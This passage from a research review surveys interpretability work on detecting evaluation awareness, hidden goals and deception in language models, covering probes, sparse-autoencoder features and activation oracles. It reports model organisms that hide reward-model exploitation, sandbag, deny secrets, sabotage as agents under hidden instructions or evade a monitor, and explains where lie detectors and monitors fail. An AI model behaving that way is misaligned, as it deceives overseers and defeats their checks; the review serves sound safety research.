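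An AUC of 0.3 is as informative as one of 0.7, because the probe separates the groups equally well but gets the sign wrong. The distance from chance, |AUC − 0.5|, measures this separation. A sweep that picks the layer with the highest AUC will therefore miss layers where the information is present but the direction is reversed. Heidari and colleagues tested five other models, but their paper is inconsistent about where those peak, with one appendix saying middle to late depth and another early to middle.

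A more serious problem is that these probes may be detecting the format of a test rather than its purpose. Benchmark questions tend to have answer options, labels and a formal tone. Viliana Devbunova tested for this problem in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) at ten layers between 8 and 31. At every layer, ordinary probes classified more than 94% of real-use prompts written in benchmark format as tests. Probes trained on pairs that separate format from purpose learned to recognise purpose, also at every layer. The layer where an ordinary probe works best could therefore be the layer where benchmark format is easiest to recognise. A prompt's purpose appears to be readable over most of the network's depth.

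Nayan and colleagues found support for this in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their best difference-in-means probe had an AUC of 0.71 on SAD, while a logistic regression fitted to the SAD prompts themselves reached 0.996. Most of the layer curves for evaluation awareness therefore show how well one rather crude direction transfers from a small set of training prompts. They may be a poor measure of how much information each layer holds.

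### A planted goal, and questions in general

The evidence on goals comes from one model organism. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained activation-to-text models on several versions of Claude. One was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit supposed biases in the reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. As a result, it has odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An auditor would want to discover these habits, but even more that the model has them because it is exploiting these biases.

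Descriptions of a layer just before the midpoint mentioned reward-model bias, even when the prompt was only a general question such as "What is your hidden goal?". When the researchers trained the describing model on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, its descriptions often named individual biases but no longer mentioned reward models. Earlier work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues also found features for reward-model bias at the earlier depth but none at later layers.

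This fits the idea that late layers turn abstract concepts into output. The general reason for adding chocolate would be present halfway through, and by two-thirds of the way the model would be working on the chocolate itself. But the researchers compared only two depths in one model, and a tool can miss a concept that is present. At the layer just before the midpoint, the descriptions mentioned reward-model bias, but an SAE trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes and none for the bias. The describing model may similarly have missed the concept at two-thirds depth.

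The same team read evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 from a layer two-thirds of the way through, the only depth they used for that model. At least one abstract concept can therefore be read at that depth.

Activation oracles are activation-to-text models fine-tuned to answer questions. The original recipe used layers at 25%, 50% and 75% depth. A sweep of single layers, published in 2026, found that the oracle did best at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B, at 62% depth. Using layers 21 to 25 together worked better still. The benchmark mixes varied tasks, such as spotting flattery, guessing the numbers in a sum and noticing that a model is about to change its mind. So 62% is a good compromise for an investigator who does not know in advance what to ask, but it may not be the best depth for any particular concept.

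| Concept | Model | Method | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering deceptively on instruction | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Shift in SAE features, Long and colleagues | 31–50%, peak at 50% |
| Answering deceptively on instruction | Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | Shift in SAE features, Long and colleagues | Peak at 50% |
| The answer the model will give, true or not | The same two models | Linear probes, Long and colleagues | 44% and 50% |
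| Evaluation awareness | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Difference-in-means probe, Nguyen and colleagues | About 30% |
| Evaluation awareness | 35 open models | Difference-in-means probe, Nayan and colleagues | Median 46%, range 3–100% |
| Evaluation awareness | Qwen 2.5, six sizes | Difference-in-means probe, Manek | 33%, 96%, 97%, 56%, 2% and 3%, smallest to largest |
| Evaluation awareness | Gemma 2, three sizes | Difference-in-means probe, Manek | 89%, 98% and 30%, smallest to largest |
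| Evaluation awareness | Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B | Difference-in-means probe on the last token, Heidari and colleagues | First few layers |
| Evaluation awareness | Claude Opus 4.6 | Descriptions in text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Readable at 67%, the only depth tried |
| Reward-model bias | Claude Haiku 3.5 variant | Descriptions in text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Just under 50%, not found at 67% |
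| General questions | Qwen3-8B | Activation oracle, one layer at a time | 62% |

Some papers count layers from 0 and others from 1, so the percentages can be off by one layer.

### Why the best layer for reading may not be the layer that matters

The residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote, so a concept can be easiest to read well after the model has computed it, once later layers have strengthened it or removed what obscured it. The model may also use the concept at yet another layer. When a later word depends on information stored at an earlier token, an attention head has to fetch it from there. If that head is in layer 30, changing the stored activation at layer 40 is too late to affect what the head fetches, even if a probe reads the concept perfectly at layer 40.

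When Claude is asked to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it often ends the second line with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 3.5 already represents "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before it writes any of the second, and located the layer where this planning happens.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to change the plan. They took the description of the activation at the line break and edited it, turning "rabbit" into "mouse", "habit" into "house" and "carrots" into "cheese". A second trained model then converted the edited text back into an activation m. They put m in place of the original activation h, rescaled to the same length:

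h → ‖h‖ · m ÷ ‖m‖

In Haiku 3.5, this consistently made the model write "mouse" when applied at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. In Opus 4.6, it changed nothing at the layer the team used for reading, two-thirds of the way through the model, although a rabbit rhyme had plainly appeared in the descriptions at that layer.

A gentler intervention did work in Opus 4.6 about half the time. The researchers converted the unedited description back as well, giving r, and added only the difference between the two:

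h → h + α · ‖h‖ · (m − r) ÷ ‖m − r‖

Some of the results were odd, such as a line about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The team suggests that the plan may have most of its influence at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. An inaccurate reconstruction would also explain why adding a difference worked better than replacing the activation, since only replacement discards what the description left out. The comparison between Haiku and Opus changes both the model and the layer, so it can't show that the layer alone was responsible. Repeating the replacement at several layers of Opus 4.6 would be a better test.

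In another experiment, editing did affect Opus 4.6 at the same depth. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, the user asked for an odd number, and the model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. How well editing works at a given layer can therefore depend on what is being changed.

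For evaluation awareness, good probes have often made weak levers. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They measured what share of the loss an intervention recovered:

recovery = (accuracy after steering − 15.6%) ÷ (58.6% − 15.6%)

Adding the probe directions recovered less than 5%. SAE features from layer 50 recovered up to 25%, and a sentence in the prompt about being deployed recovered 83%. But a feature for Japanese emoticons also recovered about 22%, so a recovery of this size is poor evidence that the model was using the concept in question. The test was also hard for the probes because a prompt had told the model to do badly, so its awareness of being tested may have had little to do with its poor performance.

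Nayan and colleagues steered three models at one layer at a time, which changed the models' AUC for telling test transcripts from real ones by at most 0.017. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layers 4, 9 and 15 together, the AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.55, and a random vector had almost no effect. They conclude that the intervention has to cover several layers, which is plausible for a concept that many layers write and read. However, they did not test single-layer and multi-layer steering on the same model.

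One of their three single-layer models was Qwen3-8B, in which Heidari and colleagues got a large effect from one layer. They used a different measure, a score from 0 to 3 for how clearly the model's text showed that it thought it was being tested. Steering raised the average score by up to 1.5 points, and only within a narrow band of layers. Evidently, the same direction can strongly affect what a model writes about being tested but hardly affect how well it recognises a test.

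Heidari and colleagues also followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through its training. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the concept remained as readable as before, and the probe direction at the best layer barely changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between stages. Yet steering had a larger effect on the output at each later stage.

### Are these the layers that are hard to describe?

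Only three of the models with explanation scores by layer also appear in these studies, and they give three different answers.

The two results match most closely in Gemma 2 9B. *SAEExplainer* found that descriptions of the model's features were worse at 50% depth than at 30% or 70%, and Long and colleagues found the largest shift under deceptive prompts at 50%. Their probes for the model's answer also did best there. If the dip in description quality is real, a layer's features can be hard to describe even where a probe can most easily read what the model is about to answer. Poor descriptions would be a much bigger obstacle for an auditor browsing a dictionary of features without knowing what to look for. The dip is uncertain, though, because Paulo and colleagues found that description scores stayed level through the middle of the same model.

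Evaluation awareness in Gemma 2 9B peaks at either 10% or 98% depth, depending on which study is right. At 10%, it would be close to the first few layers, which Paulo and colleagues found hardest to describe. At 98%, it would be deeper than any layer *SAEExplainer* tested, and descriptions of a feature's effects were already getting worse near the deepest layers tested.

In Gemma 2 2B, *FADE* found layer 12 of 26 the hardest to interpret. The best probes for evaluation awareness are later, outside this difficult region, at 64% depth in the base version and 88% in the chat version. In Llama 3.2 1B, the best probes are at about 40% depth in the chat version and 93% in the base version. The chat version's best probe is therefore well before the last layer, where Zeng and colleagues found that SAEs lose the most information, while the base version's is close to it.

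The best support for the original worry about late layers comes from GPT-2 XL and BERT, the two models whose explanation scores fell steadily with depth, but none of the studies that located deception, goals or evaluation awareness used either model. A layer's explanation score is also an average over many features, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Long and colleagues found a few features in the middle and last layers of Llama that were almost switches, on under one kind of instruction and off under the other. Features like these would be fairly easy to describe even in a layer with a low average score.

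## Detecting deception from activations

An auditor can train a linear probe on examples of honesty and deception, then run it on everything a model writes. Such probes have detected nearly all the lies in some tests and done worse than guessing in others. Many of the failures occur at layers where a differently trained probe succeeds, so depth is unlikely to be their main cause.

### From labelled examples to an alarm

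For an activation vector h, a probe computes

score = w · h + b
probability of deception = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

where w has one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.4, −1) and b = 0.1, the score is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.8 and the probability is 0.69. The usual training method, logistic regression, adjusts w and b until the correct labels of the training examples are as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) also tests the simpler difference-in-means method, which Nguyen and colleagues used for evaluation awareness.

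Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their main probe on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct after layer 22 of 80. Their training examples come in pairs. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other a dishonest person. Both continue with the same true fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest animal on earth". The researchers supplied these facts themselves, so the training set contains no lies. They also left out the last five tokens of each fact, so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely at every token the probe learned from. Ideally, the two examples in a pair differ only in whether the model intends to deceive.

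To score a new response, they apply the probe to each token and average the results. They flag the response if the average exceeds a fixed threshold, set so that 1% of the model's answers to Alpaca, a dataset of everyday requests that have little to do with deception, would exceed it.

### Catch rates and false alarms

The probe then had to detect deception in four more realistic settings, where Llama wrote the responses itself.

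| Test | Situation | Honest and deceptive responses | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying | The model plays a character with a reason to lie | 84 and 203 | 0.964 |
| Insider trading, report | The model has traded on an illegal tip and reports the trade to its manager | 669 and 336 | 0.999 |
| Insider trading, follow-up | The manager asks directly whether it knew | 24 and 630 | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging | The prompt tells the model to get questions on dangerous topics wrong | 511 and 420 | 0.983 |

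At the 1% threshold, the probe flagged 95–99% of the deceptive responses. These figures exclude ambiguous responses, including 324 in the trading reports. The AUC for the follow-up question is based on only 24 honest answers.

The AUC compares deceptive answers with honest answers in the same setting, while the catch rate compares deceptive answers with ordinary chat. Honest answers in these settings scored much higher than ordinary chat and often exceeded the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think the probe responds partly to whether a situation is related to deception. If so, its false-alarm rate would be well above 1% wherever honest answers deal with delicate subjects.

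The threshold was fragile. When the researchers moved the probe two layers later, it caught almost none of the insider-trading lies, although its scores still separated them from honest answers fairly well. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), who repeated the work in *Did you lie?*, also found an error in the released code, which calculated the threshold from the pooled scores of all tokens instead of the average score of each response. Correcting this lowered the catch rate on the roleplaying test from 96% to 73.2%.

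Even the original catch rate would produce mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive. Out of 100,000 responses, 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest responses, which is 999. The share of alarms that are true is

95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

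The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be true. Even without that improvement, the probe would save an auditor a lot of reading, because the 1,094 flagged responses would include 95 of the 100 lies. But a single alarm would be weak evidence that a particular response was deceptive.

The probe's mistakes include a roleplaying example in which an employee honestly admits to having exaggerated their part in a project. The confession scored at the top of the range for ordinary chat, and the researchers suspect that the probe tracks something close to morality as well as honesty. In another example, a student invents a family emergency to excuse late work. The probe scored the lie as deceptive, but the apology around it scored as honest and pulled the average just below the threshold.

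GPT-4o did about as well as the probe when it judged the full transcripts. The lies in these tests are fairly blatant, and the model being tested often states its intention in its written reasoning. The probe could sometimes tell honest and deceptive responses apart on identical stretches of standard wording, which hints that it can detect something a reader can't. But the tests don't show that it would catch a lie that a careful reader would miss.

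### Other kinds of lies

Later in 2025, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a large collection of honest and deceptive responses from six scenarios. In some scenarios a prompt induces the model to lie, and in others the model learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues report that probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

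Cooney and colleagues found a large gap between prompted and trained lies. They built 13 model organisms, each with a secret that it mentions in its reasoning but denies in its answers. One was trained to treat the user as female. It translates "I went to the bakery" into French with the feminine form of the verb, but when the user asks directly, it denies knowing their gender.

The detectors were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed. Guessing scores 0.5. A probe built with the Goldowsky-Dill method had a median of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on the trained model organisms. Its AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary chat no longer separated the two groups.

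Another of their probes reads the activations when the model answers "yes" or "no" to whether it just lied. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. When the researchers put the gender secret in an ordinary model's prompt instead of training it in, this probe scored 0.85, so training had probably weakened the signal. The other probe did no better than chance even with the secret in the prompt, so it apparently didn't generalise to this kind of lie.

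Such failures may occur partly because a single probe learns only one kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which choices most affect performance. They varied the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the facts that followed them, the tokens and the layer. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%. The Gemma comparison covered only three layers, between about 50% and 75% depth, so it doesn't show how well probes work near the input or output.

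They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689. The best single replacement raised the average to 0.721, and choosing the best type of probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

The larger gain is an upper bound, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing how the probes scored on it. To check this, they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, where it again scored best in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% expected by chance. On artificial datasets where they knew the type of deception beforehand, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types but was among the three best for only eight. The types therefore partly overlap.

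The largest gain was on a set of questions from MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. The standard probe had an AUC of 0.374 there, so it tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained on lying under pressure reached 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about faults in the 737 MAX, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

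Detectors that are not linear probes also have trouble generalizing to new types of lies. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples from models that produced the lies themselves, in 12 settings. Some models played chess badly to avoid a threatened shutdown. Others chose a wrong answer because a star marked it, then gave a different reason. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types to answer whether they had lied. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only about 0.70–0.75 on the rest.

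How well training carried over depended on how similar the two settings looked. Training on a model's denials that it could make pictures out of text helped to detect deliberately bad chess, since both involve a claimed inability. Training on factual lies did not help with roleplay, so training on lies the models themselves had told was not enough to make a detector general. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached an AUC of 0.98–0.99 without fine-tuning when asked whether a transcript contained a lie.

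In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested whether a probe fails because the activations lack the information it needs. They trained a probe on the roleplaying dataset at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It had AUCs of 0.706 on the trading reports and 0.606 on the sandbagging test. They then reduced the activations to their top 100 principal components (the main directions of variation) and trained new probes directly on the target datasets. These reached AUCs of 0.936 and 0.869 at the same layer. The layer evidently contained a better direction than the one the roleplaying probe had learned.

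A small number of components was enough to fix most of this. With 8–15 of them, chosen with the help of labels from the new setting, a probe trained only on roleplaying did nearly as well as one trained on the new setting. An auditor would not have those labels, so Yoo and Skapars also asked a language model to describe each component and judge whether it would carry over to other settings. They measured the benefit as

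gap closed = (AUC with the judge's choice − original AUC) ÷ (best AUC − original AUC)

This is (0.881 − 0.706) ÷ (0.929 − 0.706), or 78%, for the trading reports, but only 25% for sandbagging. A written description of a direction can therefore help choose a better probe, though the evidence comes from one layer of one model.

### Which answers count as deceptive

All these scores are valid only if the labels are right. Smith and colleagues doubt that they are, because the dangerous kind of deception is strategic, meaning that a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player bluffs because of what the other player will believe, and would act differently if that player couldn't be fooled, whereas an opossum plays dead by reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum than the poker player.

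Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a model is deliberately concealing its reasons. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to favour loan applicants of certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It began describing the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. The model might have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it might just have acquired a habit of describing some people harshly. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to change what the model believes about the monitor and see whether its behaviour changes too.

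Roleplay makes labelling harder still. In one MASK scenario, a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House must tell the president whether its documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its answer as fiction, describing a ramrod posture and a steady voice. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, although Gemini may not have been trying to fool anyone. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim, and they think Gemini had probably accepted it.

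Some labels are wrong for more ordinary reasons. Hopkins and colleagues had GPT-5 review their labels with full information about each case, and about 25% of the labels changed. Cooney and colleagues checked a Liars' Bench setting in which a model gives a wrong answer after the user threatens to do harm with the right one. An automated reviewer disagreed with 13% of the honest labels and 34% of the lying ones. If the reviewer was always right, a perfect detector would appear to have a balanced accuracy of

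(66% + 87%) ÷ 2 ≈ 77%

Wrong labels of this kind can lower a score considerably, but they can't bring a perfect detector down to chance.

Ambiguous training labels can also mislead a probe. Suppose a probe is meant to detect true answers, but in all its training examples the true answer is also the one the model was told to give. The labels fit both properties, so the probe might learn either. In a deceptive context the two answers differ, so a probe that learned to detect the prescribed answer will get almost everything backwards. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that the AUC for truth and the AUC for the prescribed answer must then add up to 1. In its experiments, probes trained only on obedient, truthful answers scored near zero at the last layer, while probes trained on a mixture of truthful and deceptive contexts reached 1.000 at the same layer. The experiments randomised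 how the model's outputs encoded its answers, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the output.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception, and finds that they differ most in their mix of training data. Developers describe some of the probes as deception detectors but trained them on labels that only distinguish lies from true statements.

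Researchers who try to detect lies rather than deception don't have to establish intent, but they still have to establish belief, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Showing that a model holds such a belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only build benchmarks from lies that some method can already detect, and every benchmark leaves out the rest.

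### Training on 163,016 transcripts

FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (March 2026) called for experiments with much larger and more varied datasets. Hollinsworth and colleagues, also at FAR.AI, then built such a dataset. It contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half honest and half deceptive. They label a statement deceptive if the model believes it is false, regardless of intent. In nearly all the training data, a reader can spot the falsehood from the transcript or from well-known facts. For example, a model gives a wrong answer, the user asks whether it answered accurately, and the model replies "Yes".

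The researchers use similar questions when they test the probes. They add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to a transcript, fill in each of the two possible replies, and compute

contrast = probe score after "Yes" − probe score after "No"

Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out. This should help with the problem Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had, where an honest answer scored higher just because it was connected with deception.

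In one set of tests, AI agents had a legitimate task and, in some runs, a hidden instruction to carry out a harmful side task. The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two collections of such tasks, while the best language models that monitored only the agents' actions had AUCs of 0.977 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the steps after the side task had begun, the best probe for Qwen3.5-397B caught 25–28 percentage points more than a monitor using Kimi K3.

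This comparison favours the probes in one respect, because the agents had read the secret instruction, which could leave traces in their activations, while the text monitors could see neither that instruction nor the agents' reasoning. The honest examples did include the steps before each side task began, so detecting the instruction alone would not have been enough. But the agents were following orders to sabotage, and their activations might be different if they had come up with the plan themselves.

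More training data kept improving the results, which had not levelled off at the full size of the dataset. The probes also generalised to falsehoods that a reader couldn't identify from the transcript. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, every type of probe had an AUC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Nobody had trained or told the models to lie about these subjects for the study.

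The team also tested the probes on eight organisms with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The probes' AUCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a secret about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one that deliberately makes mistakes in mathematics.

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the low score may be correct, because this organism may not believe it has the goal when someone merely asks about it. The AUC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already included an example of its bad mathematics. Cooney and colleagues had found that it thinks about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions, so it could be aware of the goal while doing mathematics and unaware of it at other times. But one could use this explanation to excuse almost any failure of a lie detector.

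Another organism supports the idea that beliefs depend on context. It steers business customers towards renting computers from a fictional company and denies doing so, but behaves normally with users of the free service. The probe separates its false denials to business customers from honest denials almost perfectly, but flags only 2% of its denials of the same goal to free users. A probe can therefore miss a goal that the model holds only in situations the auditor hasn't tried.

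A simpler method, self-report, did about as well as the transformer-based probe on the organisms. It compares the probability that the model would admit to the falsehood with the probability that it would deny it. Self-report had a median AUC of 0.913 across the eight organisms, and the probe had 0.908. The tests included only lies that another model could identify from the organism's written reasoning, so they may have left out the lies that are hardest to detect.

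### Features labelled "deception"

Probes must be trained on examples of deception. An auditor who has none could search an SAE's dictionary for features whose descriptions mention lying and check whether they activate. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which a language model secretly leads one of two teams. The other players demand to know which team it is on, and it will probably lose if it answers truthfully. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played as few as two games.

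In Gemma, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one of the features the researchers expected to respond, labelled "secrecy in interactions", did so reliably. They then steered over 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, turning them down as far as possible and, in some cases, up. The model still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. Steering a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the method worked for at least some concepts.

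The labels may be wrong, a common problem with automatic descriptions, or they may describe the subject of a text rather than what the writer is doing. A feature that is active on stories about betrayal would not necessarily respond to "I am a Snail", which looks like an ordinary sentence unless one knows that it is false. The features that Long and colleagues found to behave almost like on/off switches don't contradict this, because the instructions in that study explicitly mentioned deception.

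DeLeeuw and colleagues got a more promising result when they ignored the labels. They used 149 prompts to tempt Llama to trade on inside information, then compared the average activity of every feature when the model traded and when it refused. The trades and refusals formed visibly separate clusters. However, a model that makes an illegal trade isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. The features that differed most concerned securities regulation, financial transactions, code for executing trades and quantity fields in structured data, so the clusters may show only that text about making a trade differs from text about refusing one. The study also didn't test whether the pattern could classify new responses.

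A small 2026 study by an independent researcher found a more specific difference. It used a public copy of an organism that exploits its reward model and hides this goal. For 3,573 prompts, the researcher compared one answer that conceals the goal with another that confesses it, using SAE features at layer 50 of 80. With 65,536 features to test, many would differ by chance at the usual significance level of 0.05, so the researcher divided that level by the number of features:

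0.05 ÷ 65,536 ≈ 0.00000076

The study reports 43 features below this limit, though one of its five listed examples is not below it. The difference disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation instead of the answer alone.

Some of the 43 features appear to reflect style. One is active on phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on polite openings such as "That's an excellent question". The answers came from a dataset, and the concealing ones use different words from the confessing ones. The original Llama, which had no hidden goal, also showed part of the difference when it read the same answers. One feature differed only in the trained organism, so training did change something, but no experiment tested whether any of these features causes the concealment.

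Features also did worse than raw activations as the input to a probe. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on the SAE features of their paired examples, it failed to generalise to the four tests. A probe trained on roleplaying features worked better, but not as well as one trained on raw activations.

### Depth, labels or several kinds of deception

Better training examples help a great deal at the same layer, which suggests that depth is not the main problem. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689, probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest had AUCs of at least 0.993 in nine out of ten cases. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because such a probe can use anything in the dataset that correlates with lying, such as topic or tone. *The Truth Was Never Gone* provides stronger evidence, because its probes succeeded or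 failed at the last layer depending on which contexts they were trained on.

The choice of layer still affects whether an alarm works in practice. Moving a probe two layers ruined its threshold, and Cooney and colleagues chose their layers using prompted lies, so other layers might have worked better for trained lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues use six layers to avoid depending on one. But that doesn't show that earlier probes failed because they were too deep or too shallow.

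Bad labels account for more of the failures. Mistakes in the test labels lower every detector's score, and if an organism doesn't believe what it is supposed to be hiding, even a perfect lie detector would do no better than chance. But bad labels can't explain every failure. Hollinsworth and colleagues got good results on most of the organisms where the probes of Cooney and colleagues had failed, so a usable signal must have been there. The later probes used more varied training data, more layers and a contrast between two replies, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

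Deception also seems to take several forms inside a model. Natarajan and colleagues grouped their 16 types of probe by how similarly they scored the same responses and found four clusters, one of which contained only the probe for counterfeiting. This limits what a probe trained on one kind of lie can do, but it doesn't rule out a general detector. With the full dataset, an average of simple linear probes came within 0.05 AUC of the more elaborate detectors on most of the larger models in the agent tests. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probes scored 0.89 and the best detectors scored 0.98.

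## Models that translate activations into text

Probes need labelled examples, and sparse autoencoders are limited to the features in their dictionaries. Activation-to-text models avoid both restrictions by describing an activation in ordinary sentences. Activation oracles answer questions about an activation, while natural language autoencoders describe it without being asked a question.

### Why free text may suit abstract concepts

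Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that a method with a fixed inventory can't express concepts outside it. A list of active features also leaves out how its items relate to each other. Features for "deception" and "tool output" might both be active whether a model is lying about a tool's output or has noticed someone else lying about it, but a sentence can state who is deceiving whom.

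Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a natural language autoencoder on one of these conversations. Well before the model wrote any Russian, the autoencoder's descriptions presented the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples. It is hard to think of a question that would have led them to these examples, or of a single dictionary feature that would have conveyed the same information as the descriptions.

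If features in the middle layers get low explanation scores because no single word fits them, sentences should help most in those layers. This is plausible, but to confirm it, researchers would have to compare labels and free text on the same activations at every depth. Some recent tools combine the two approaches. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to describe a dictionary feature from its direction, without examples of text that activates it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores individual phrases against an activation instead of letting a model write freely.

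Free text also has a drawback that dictionaries and probes largely avoid, because the model writing it can add its own inferences. Anthropic gives the example of a language model that has noticed several things about a user but hasn't concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion itself and attribute it to the language model.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to accept another model's activations as part of a prompt. An oracle starts as a copy of the target, the model it will examine. The researcher writes a prompt with the number of the layer, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. The oracle processes the prompt normally for two layers. At each placeholder, the software then adds the target's activation v to the oracle's own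 activation h, after rescaling v to the length of h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v ÷ ‖v‖

If h has length 10 and v has length 250, the software divides v by 25 before adding it. This scaling lets the oracle take activations from any layer, or differences between activations, without separate calibration. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing h with v, but the activations at the placeholders then grew as much as 100,000-fold during training.

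The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicts the text just before or after the place the activations came from. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, about topics such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. The remaining 64,000 are questions about the target's system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation, such as to talk like a pirate. Training an oracle for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B took only about 10 hours on one GPU.

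Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that earlier researchers had trained to keep secrets. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B each give hints about a secret word but never state it. The researchers told each model to reveal its word, gave the oracle activations from that prompt, and asked it, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a version of Llama 3.3 70B that follows encoded instructions but won't reveal them, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. A third set of models act on a belief about the user's gender but deny having one, and the oracle identified the gender 97% of the time.

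Simple prompting, in which the model completes a user message that begins "The secret is...", worked better than the oracle on the encoded instructions but not on the other two secrets. The researchers wrote two questions for each task and kept the one that did better on validation prompts.

In all these tests, the oracle had trained only on the original model, never on a fine-tuned copy. To see how far this generalises, Karvonen and colleagues taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people, gave them a prompt containing only a name, and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models (about 5% without oracle training) and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The low scores may be partly due to the fine-tuned models, which may not have represented the facts very robustly. They themselves answered over 80% of open questions about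 these people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions.

Most of these results come from activations at 50% depth. Results on the secret-keeping tasks were worse at 75% depth, while accuracy on the classification tasks was about the same from 25% to 75%. Classification accuracy dropped sharply at 0% and 10%, but the oracles had not been trained on layers that early.

### More layers and better questions

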